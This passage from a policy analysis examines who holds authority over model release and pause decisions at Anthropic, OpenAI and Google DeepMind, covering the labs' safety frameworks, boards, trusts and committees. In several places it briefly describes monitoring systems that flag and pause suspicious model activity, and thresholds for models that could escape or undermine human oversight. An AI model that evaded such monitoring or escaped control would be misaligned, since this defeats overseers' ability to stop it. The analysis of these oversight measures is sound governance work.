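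The dual role seems reasonable for finding problems but poorly suited to settling disputes about them. A separate deputy with their own staff and direct access to the board could add some of the missing independence without losing the knowledge, but the policy does not require one.

### Who loosened the commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional form of that commitment in February 2026. Under Anthropic's procedure for changing the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The officer who would have had to enforce a pause was thus one of the two people who could propose dropping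 that commitment, and the trustees had no vote. The changelog covers the rewrite in two sentences and does not record how anyone voted.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was the danger of pausing while less careful rivals continued. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also said that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid, and that it could no longer specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Finally, Anthropic said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The Risk Reports and the trust's veto over arguments from marginal risk support that claim.

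Two firm commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor has such a model without strong safety measures. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

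Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents, so loosening the policy did not release it from the laws that GovAI traces to policies of this kind. Inside the company, the rewrite weakened the RSO's position, although the officer kept the right of joint approval. Under version 2.2, an officer who wanted a pause could cite a rule that required one, but under version 3.0 the officer usually has to persuade the chief executive that a pause is worthwhile, or refuse to sign without knowing what will follow.

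Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei's essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. The written rules may soon cover such steps, since Anthropic plans a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

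### The trust, the founders and an appeal over the chief executive's head

On paper, the trust is the strongest check on Anthropic's management. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, says the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. If they thought the chief executive was taking unacceptable risks, they could appoint directors willing to replace him.

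The co-founders hold most of the other shareholder power. A holding company owned by the seven of them has a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so four founders who agree can decide almost anything that goes to a shareholder vote. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

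The founders cannot remove the trust's directors with that vote alone. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of shares that carries votes on a few limited matters. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described these as tie-breaker votes. The employees could therefore safeguard the trust, though most of them probably also have a financial interest in the company's growth.

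The terms for changing the trust have long been hard for outsiders to find out. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement was not public as of early October 2026, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Because the company's charter did not let other shareholders override the trust, loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling it must be in the unpublished agreement.

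The trust's rights over Risk Reports are easier to remove than its right to elect directors. Its veto over arguments from marginal risk and its power to demand an external review exist only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can amend after merely consulting the trustees. The trust has some indirect protection, because it elects most of the directors who would decide on any amendment.

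Someone who wants to appeal over Amodei's head would go first to the board, which is chaired by his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. As of early October, before the share sale, four of the board's seven seats were for the trust's directors, but one of those four was vacant. If the three remaining trust directors had opposed the other three on a risk decision, the vote would have been tied, and loops notes that the chief executive had the right to break ties. He could therefore have decided an appeal against himself. If the vacancy were filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three by voting together.

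The next step would be the trust, but the policy does not list it among the recipients of staff reports. The trustees may also struggle to judge a technical dispute. In late October there were four: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Two had joined since June. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An external review would help the trustees by giving them evidence from outside management. Removing directors is a much more drastic remedy and would probably take longer than a launch.

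An RSO who loses an argument with the chief executive has no written right to appeal to the board or the trust. A co-founder in the post could do so anyway at little personal risk. An RSO from outside that group would have no share in the founders' vote, and the policy's promise to protect people who report breaches might not cover an officer who complains that the chief executive followed the correct procedure but made a bad decision.

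## The written rules at OpenAI: from the Safety Advisory Group to the Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on a release. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises that person, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive needs the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement on a Risk Report. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring agreements with two state attorneys general give its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stronger powers than the framework does, but the contract that is supposed to put one of those powers into effect is not public.

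### One model's path to release

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that might help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon would be at the High level. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but usually not small updates to an existing model unless their capabilities have jumped unexpectedly. If it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides, and this is one of the few decisions on which it has the final word.

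Staff then run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the dangerous level. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. A high score alone isn't enough for a finding, because the SAG also considers how reliable the tests are.

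If the model has crossed the threshold, the SAG needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also lists the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest better ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, the group is to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so its members have to consider how much their advice would disrupt the launch before the chief executive sees it.

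The chief executive or a delegate then decides. Appendix B of the framework makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks", meaning those that remain with the safeguards in place. The framework also forbids the release of a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the chief executive can reject the SAG's opinion on whether the safeguards are sufficient and still plausibly claim to be following the framework. Appendix B doesn't require a written answer to the SAG, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary.

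Finally, the SSC can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision or order a different course. The framework does not require a launch to wait for this review.

The SAG's internal rules weaken it further. Its chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and OpenAI's leadership appoints both the chair and the members. If most members opposed a release but the chair supported it, the chair's view could apparently become the group's recommendation. A chief executive who wanted more favourable advice might therefore need to replace only the chair, and the framework already expects that post to rotate.

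OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic requires its board and its trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on an argument of this kind. OpenAI does not require a board vote, though having to announce the change may deter some uses of the clause.

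### What happened to the Preparedness team

OpenAI (2023) built the first version of the framework around a dedicated Preparedness team. The team ran the tests, forecast new risks and kept a scorecard of how dangerous the company's models were. It could ask the SAG to handle an urgent risk on a fast track, and it could propose changes to the framework. It sent a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board.

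The 2025 version doesn't mention a Preparedness team. Appendix B names only the SAG, the leader of the safety organisation, the company's leadership, the SSC and the board. The framework assigns most of the team's old duties to an unspecified "we" and drops the monthly report. Whether OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026 is disputed, but the 2025 framework contained no rule about the team that this would have broken.

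The monthly report had given the directors regular information from people who worked below the chief executive. The 2023 version also promised that directors would get the documents they needed "without needing to proactively ask", and that OpenAI's leadership would consult the board when appointing the SAG. Neither promise is in the 2025 version. The board can still demand any information it wants, but directors who don't know about a problem are unlikely to ask for the report that describes it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board kept its formal authority but lost some of the information it would need to exercise that authority.

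Other changes replaced fixed rules with judgment. In 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk before and after adding safeguards. It could release only models that scored "medium" or below afterwards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. Under the 2025 version, the standard is whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI called the old method of repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed", which is fair, because a clever user may still get dangerous help from a model that refused such requests in a test. But the new standard depends more on judgment, so it matters more who applies it.

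The testing schedule also became looser. The 2023 version required new tests whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) more than doubled. The 2025 version requires tests before deployment, and at some point during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk. In 2023 OpenAI promised that independent outsiders would audit its tests. In 2025 it promised outside testing only where it considered this warranted and suitable testers were available.

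The SAG's role did become somewhat clearer. In 2023 its task was to assess the cases it received and forward them with suggestions. It now approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. These changes did not make the group more independent. Both versions include, in almost the same words, the rule against filibusters, the chief executive's final say and the board's power to reverse decisions.

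The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest, although OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said its new safeguards needed a broader approach than the existing framework provides. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a separate framework for its training runs.

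### The committee before the restructuring

OpenAI created the SSC in 2024 to review the company's safety decisions, and chief executive Sam Altman was initially one of its members. The committee spent 90 days reviewing safety and security practices and then sent recommendations to the full board.

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (September 2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee, along with the full board, would oversee launches and have the authority to delay one until the company had addressed any safety concerns. The wording left unclear whether the committee could order a delay if the rest of the board disagreed.

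OpenAI also said the committee would approve a new, integrated safety framework with clear criteria for launching models. But the SSC has no vote on changes to the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published seven months later. The SAG makes a recommendation on a proposed change, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may have meant a different document, but the Preparedness Framework, which governs its most serious risks, also doesn't mention the committee's power to delay a release. Until late 2025, the only public basis for that power was a blog post, which a company can easily replace.

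### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI's main business became a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public mission as well as profit. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions they set out in a memorandum and a statement. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, goes through 20 of these conditions. Several of them affect who decides whether a model is safe.

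The clearest condition gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) itself the power to require measures that reduce risk, up to halting a model's release. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, gives the board the power to reverse decisions. The SSC is now a committee of the nonprofit's board, outside the company it supervises. The published conditions do not state any right for the chief executive to overrule the SSC if it halts a launch.

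The agreements also provide for a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. This right could matter considerably more than the power to halt a release. The committee can halt a launch only if its part-time directors learn about the problem in time and decide to intervene. Under a right of approval, the company would have to bring every launch to the committee first and wait until it approved. The directors might still approve some dangerous launches because they rely on what the company tells them.

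The chair of the SSC, Kolter, may sit on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, whose meetings he has the right to observe. He can hear the commercial arguments for a launch without voting on the corporation's board or owing a duty to its shareholders. This protects the chair's independence but not that of the other members.

On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A director who wants to delay a lucrative launch therefore doesn't have to show that the delay would benefit shareholders. But a director who sincerely believes that humanity will be better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals could support a risky launch on those grounds.

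It is also less clear how the rule applies to the person who makes the launch decision, because the duty falls on directors. Altman is a director, but the Preparedness Framework lets him designate someone else to decide, and that person might not be one.

The nonprofit can also take the more drastic step of removing the corporation's directors, whom it alone appoints. The leaders of both organisations must meet the attorneys general regularly, and an attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the corporation's control or mission. These terms let the attorneys general monitor OpenAI, but they don't give a regulator a role in its launch decisions.

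### An unpublished contract and a part-time committee

OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. A release clearly seems to qualify, but it is harder to tell whether starting a training run, giving staff access to a new model or signing a contract with the Pentagon does. A narrow definition could let the SSC veto launches but give it no say over earlier decisions that can be just as dangerous. Not For Private Gain could not confirm that the right of approval was still in place, and asked OpenAI to disclose the contractual language that defines that right and the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

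OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and it is uncertain whether the committee's contractual rights and the nonprofit's power over directors will survive the sale. *Not For Private Gain* calls on the company to confirm that both will.

The committee's resources are also in doubt. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The corporation must supply staff and resources free of charge, but the agreement on this support is unpublished. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the case between Elon Musk and Altman that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

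A committee without its own analysts has to rely largely on what the company shows it. Free use of the corporation's analysts would not entirely solve this, since they might work for the managers whose decisions they were checking. Still, the SSC has done more than receive briefings. It has formally requested a delay twice, and Kolter testified that it held up other models by asking for more data before its final review. Even without a large staff, an expert chair can expose a weak case with a few good questions.

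Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. That is encouraging if the delays were expensive, but if they were short or convenient, the company had little reason to object, and outsiders can learn less from his testimony about what would happen in a serious dispute.

### Two boards with mostly the same directors

In early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI then appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board alone, which met a condition about six weeks before its deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, concludes that the company met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. If all 11 directors vote and a simple majority decides, the two who sit only on the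 nonprofit's board need the support of four who sit on both.

The committee may not be much more independent of the company than the full board is. Of the four members OpenAI named in September 2024, only Kolter stayed off the corporation's board. Another member, Adam D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain. The group says that six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

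There is a reasonable case for some overlap between the boards. Directors who sit on both hear about problems earlier and understand the business better. They also have to put the mission first on safety questions in both roles, which should remove most of the legal conflict. But this depends on what counts as a safety question, and OpenAI has not published its definition. If the corporation's board treats a launch date or the monitoring budget as a commercial matter, its directors may consider profits. Those who sit on both boards would then have to decide, as directors of the nonprofit, whether to object to what they had just approved.

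The agreements require annual training for these directors on their duties to each board. This may help them recognise a conflict, but a director who has argued for a launch at one meeting will find it hard to judge the same launch afresh at another.

### How strong the September 2026 critique is

Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 conditions. It rated the company compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more. It found potential breaches of three: the duty to consider only the mission on safety issues, the duty to provide the nonprofit with resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

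*Not For Private Gain*'s strongest argument is about resources, because it names specific things that should exist, such as staff who support the SSC, and OpenAI could answer it by identifying them. The argument about the mission is weaker. It relies mainly on the July intrusion into Hugging Face and the events leading up to it, which may show poor judgment but don't show that any director put profit first. The group doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier security failures, and it concedes that much of the relevant information is private. It also isn't a neutral judge, since it had opposed the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but it does credit OpenAI where it finds compliance.

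Its criticism of the Preparedness Framework is easier to check. In September, the framework was 17 months old and still described a single OpenAI board, although the company had split its governance in two. It also omitted the SSC's power to halt releases. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the group argues that the company was instead improvising safeguards for its Astra model as needed. OpenAI said in August that it was applying its strictest security to Astra and keeping many of the model's training and testing jobs paused until they met the new requirements. These measures address part of the complaint about what OpenAI did, but not the complaint that it had no standard ready.

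### The Frontier Governance Framework

*Not For Private Gain* also accuses OpenAI of weakening its rules in the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published for regulators in May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks differ sharply in what they assign to the SAG.

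| Matter | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Approving accounts of how a model could cause severe harm | SAG | Names nobody |
| Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold | SAG | Names nobody |
| Judging whether safeguards are sufficient | SAG, subject to leadership's final decision | Names nobody, but SAG recommendations inform the written justification where "available and appropriate" |
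| Deciding on release | Chief executive or delegate | Refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework |
| Changing the document | SAG recommends and leadership decides | SAG and several executives can propose, and the legal department runs the process |

The newer document therefore omits the SAG's main duties. This matters because California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow the framework it publishes under state law. If OpenAI's leadership ignored the SAG, the company would break its Preparedness Framework but might not break the document that the state can enforce. The state could argue that the newer document includes those duties by referring to Appendix B. But the document offers Appendix B only as "additional detail", which seems a weak basis for a fine.

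Some of the group's other comparisons need qualifying. The newer document has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's halt on developing Critical models, but it allows development to continue where the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies some limit. It also states that OpenAI "may" seek outside testing. The Preparedness Framework uses firmer language but lets OpenAI decide when a model warrants such testing, so the newer document weakens the commitment less than it appears to.

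The newer document is also broader in some respects. It treats harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risk categories, and it applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the level of harm in the Preparedness Framework. However, it deals mainly with models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. It is also weaker in its rules on who makes the decision, which are the rules that would help an officer in a dispute.

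The SSC has a modest role. It receives material changes "for oversight", as does the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees risk for European purposes. The text does not require either body to approve the changes. OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them.

### New checks after the summer of 2026

Since August, OpenAI has introduced or proposed several new controls on the stages before release. They rely less on the SAG and more on the people who run and monitor the models.

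Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described on August 18, an automated detector flags suspicious behaviour, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first warning, but the teams can stop it without first persuading the chief executive. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of the SAG's situation with releases.

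The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September would add a check before a training run continues. The initial guidelines give each senior reviewer a veto, so the head of safety could in principle stop a training run. The SAG, however, can only advise against releasing the finished model. OpenAI may have good reasons for this difference, since a model can escape during training before anyone has fully tested it. But a release exposes far more people to the model, and some of the harm it causes may be just as hard to undo.

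By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and another before its release. During research, the main safeguard is to contain the model. Before staff use it, OpenAI also tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended, and then monitors it closely. At release, the company adds protection against misuse by customers. It can also cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so the slow part of stopping a model is now deciding to do it. The stages fill a gap in the Preparedness Framework, which concentrates on deployment, but they also require more decisions. It would help to know whether the SAG or the SSC can block a model at each stage, and whether the SSC's right of approval covers the move to internal use.

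Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks mentions the Mission Advisory Council, so its part in a risk decision is unclear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni address their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the council, the SAG and the SSC, which they describe as sharing responsibility for overseeing safety. All three writers worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until it fired them, and Jasmine Wang co-led the work on safety cases. They warn that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. If they are right, this fear would also weaken the bodies whose powers are clear, because all of them depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong.

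The embedded assessors who started work in November might partly solve this problem. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported much tighter limits. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research said that when an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

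That condition could discourage an employee from reporting that a manager overruled a safety team. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI says its protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks their investigations are valuable, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

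The assessors evaluate, but the published plans do not require their agreement before a model launches. They could still strengthen the SSC by giving part-time directors who lack their own analysts findings to compare with what management tells them, provided the findings reach the committee before the launch.

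## The written rules at Google DeepMind: advisory councils and launch review

Google has not published which people decide whether Google DeepMind releases a new model. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), its account of its responsible AI work, gives that decision to the Launch Review forum but does not name the forum's members. The safety councils only advise. Anthropic and OpenAI identify their chief executives as the decision-makers.

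### What each body does

| Body | Stated task | Publicly known leaders or members |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles, and advises teams | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King |
| AGI Safety Council | Analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures | Shane Legg, leader |
| Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | None |
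| AGI Futures Council | Gives Google's management and Alphabet's board "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term effects of AGI | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, with no individuals named |

Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a letter to the British government, gives the fullest account of how the RSC works. When researchers proposed a model, a separate Responsible Development and Innovation team first looked for ethical and safety risks. If it found any, it worked with the developers on a written assessment, which they updated during development. The RSC read the assessment alongside the test results, then recommended whether to continue developing or deploying the model and on what conditions. Senior leaders from across the company served on the RSC in rotation.

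This gives the RSC a chance to influence a model well before launch. Google DeepMind says the council has sometimes prompted new safeguards, such as SynthID, a tool that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated material. That is some evidence of real authority, though it comes only from the company. SynthID is also useful to Google as a product, so the example doesn't show much about what happens when the council wants something the company doesn't.

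The RSC also does not control the standard it applies. In 2023, Google's AI principles listed uses that the company ruled out, such as weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google dropped that list in February 2025.

The AGI Safety Council works closely with the RSC but focuses on extreme risks from future systems. The AGI Futures Council has the most senior members and seems the least involved in individual launches. Its topics include spreading the benefits of AI, technical safety, ambitious scientific projects and international standards. Alphabet's directors could presumably order Google to stop a release, but they would be using their authority as directors, not the council's. The council may contribute to safety mainly by making some of them aware of the risks.

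### Who sits on the launch forum

No public source appears to name the forum's chair or members, or to explain how it settles disagreements. In one paragraph, Google places the forum inside Google DeepMind and says the AGI Futures Council complements it. Google does not mention the RSC or the AGI Safety Council there, so it is unclear whether the forum has to hear their advice before it decides.

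The advisory councils' power could depend on who sits on the forum and how it makes decisions. If Ibrahim or King is a member and decisions must be unanimous, one of the RSC's chairs can block a release. If the forum decides by majority, that chair has one vote among several. If the forum's own chair decides after hearing from everyone, the RSC can only advise. All three arrangements are consistent with what Google has published.

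The change of leadership in August 2026 gives the best clue to who matters in release decisions. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had run Google DeepMind, would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over from him. Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been "more formally involved in recent model releases than Hassabis" (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). This may mean that he had a seat on the forum or signed off on its decisions, but the source didn't specify. If he controls the forum, the person responsible for producing competitive models also decides whether they are safe to release.

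The forum reviews only model launches, while Google's applications go through other reviews. A model might therefore pass as a general system and later reach the public in a product that gives it new tools or access to users' data, and different people would judge the risks these add.

### What version 3.1 leaves unnamed

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, has a three-sentence section on governance. In it, Google DeepMind writes that it has a "well-established and comprehensive" governance structure, that it has clearly allocated responsibilities for assessing and reducing risk, and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews include procedures for escalation. The section doesn't name a council, a post or a person.

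The framework's main decision thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. The misuse thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Other thresholds cover AI that speeds up AI research or could escape human control.

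Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff test how close it is to each critical level. They test a later version in full only if it has meaningful new capabilities and the company believes these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The alert threshold is an earlier warning point, meant to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses it, the company can add safeguards, or move the threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. The framework refers to whoever makes each of these judgments as "we".

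This judgment matters because the company automatically treats a model below every level as acceptable for the risks that the framework covers. If a model has reached a level, "the appropriate governance function" must decide whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and the company must wait for that decision before releasing the model externally.

The function could be the Launch Review forum, the RSC or a department. It could also be on the legal side of the company, since Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) identified Tom Lue in February 2025 as both general counsel and head of governance. Google was similarly vague with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects reports on how developers manage AI risk. Google (2025) told it that the results of independent outside tests go to internal "governance groups".

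Whoever performs the function has considerable discretion. They may approve a release partly because other companies' models have weaker safeguards, and the framework doesn't require a board vote or a public notice when they do. They may also let a small group of trusted outside testers use a model without the full assessment, even if the model has reached a critical level.

Under the framework, a model that is dangerous only because people could misuse it needs the governance function's approval for external release, but not for use by Google's own staff. A model that could speed up AI research or undermine human control also needs approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating that research. Further training requires adequate security but no decision from the governance function, whatever capability level the model has reached, so the framework gives no reviewer the power to stop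 a training run.

The thresholds for AI research also depend heavily on what research managers report. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind plans to judge this using information about its own progress, which is reasonable because no outsider would know better. But stronger security would slow down the work of the managers who have that information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, these managers would have real authority over the finding even if a safety council formally made it.

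Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, had a more informative governance section than version 3.1 does. It listed the AGI Safety Council and the RSC among the bodies that might review and approve the company's response when a model crossed an alert threshold. It also had the AGI Safety Council periodically review how the company was carrying out the framework. On paper, then, the councils might approve safeguards, but not releases. Version 3.1 no longer names them. They may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer hold the company to it.

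*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a GovAI staff member, considers the new version an improvement overall, mainly because of its earlier thresholds and stronger security. But the critique faults the governance section for not explaining who can block a deployment, how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree. Thin governance rules are common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which predates version 3.1, developers' frameworks had a median score of 20% for risk governance.

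The critique also tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's apparent decision not to write a separate framework for regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written one, but a single document is easier to follow. If regulators have to enforce this document, however, its vagueness protects the company, because it would be very hard to prove that Google bypassed "the appropriate governance function" without knowing what that function is.

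### Senior chairs inside the management

Ibrahim (the chief operating officer), King (a vice president) and Legg (a co-founder) are senior enough that colleagues would find it hard to keep a project secret from them or ignore their objections altogether. It is unclear whether all three still lead the councils after the reorganisation of August and September 2026.

Their independence is more doubtful. According to the World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim*, Ibrahim's responsibilities include operations, policy and communications as well as governance and ethics. She would hear early if a model was likely to cause legal or political trouble, but she also has to keep the company running and defend it in public. King's job is more specialised. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) still gave her title as senior director in April 2025. Her promotion since then suggests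 that the company values her work, but it also shows that her career depends on the management whose projects her council reviews.

Legg's position has much the same strengths and weaknesses as that of the co-founders who have served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. But Anthropic's officer has a right of joint approval, and Anthropic's founders jointly control most of the shareholder vote, while DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google. If Legg lost an argument about a launch, he could only try to persuade others, go public or resign.

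Google has published no rule giving either council the right to take a dispute to Alphabet's board. The AGI Futures Council may offer an informal route, since some board members sit on it, but a chair who used that route would bypass Kavukcuoglu and probably Pichai.

Google has also been moving the staff who support this work. In April 2024 its *Building for our AI future* announced that Responsible AI teams from its research division would join Google DeepMind, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people, not necessarily the same staff, would leave Google DeepMind for the global affairs organisation in early September. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays *Wall Street Journal*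 reporting, describes employees' fears that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

Moving reviewers out of the organisation that builds the models has some merit. They no longer answer to the person who wants to launch, and that person can't as easily hold a refusal against them. But global affairs handles lobbying and public policy, so the reviewers now answer to people with their own interest in how Google looks to governments. The loss of access may matter even more, because a team that learns about a model late, from a summary, can tell the RSC or the launch forum little that they don't already know.

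### The ethics board and the failed bid for independence

DeepMind's founders foresaw part of this problem and obtained a promise of an ethics board to oversee the use of the company's technology when Google bought it in 2014. Google never published a list of the board's members, and the board never visibly constrained either company.

The founders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. According to its sources, one idea had been a structure like those nonprofits use, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Hassabis told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

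Google's refusal was understandable, because the proposal would have left it paying for expensive research with much less control. Before the sale, the founders could refuse to sell unless Google agreed to their terms. Afterwards they were employees, so the only people with an obvious interest in enforcing the promise worked for the company that had made it.

The same weakness affects any council inside a subsidiary. The parent company can replace the council's members, rewrite its standards, move its staff or transfer its work to another body, all without overruling a single recommendation. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the changes of August 2026 continued a gradual shift of power from DeepMind's base in London to Google's headquarters in California. One called the latest change a "small step". Google's safety councils would have little protection if the company wanted to ignore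 them, though none of this shows that it has.

### Layered review or diffuse responsibility

Google calls its approach "multi-layered", and there is a good case for having several layers. Its models go into so many products that no single officer could understand all the risks. A specialist team may notice something that a council of executives misses. An officer with sole authority might be absent, overworked or too friendly with the chief executive, whereas several bodies are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time.

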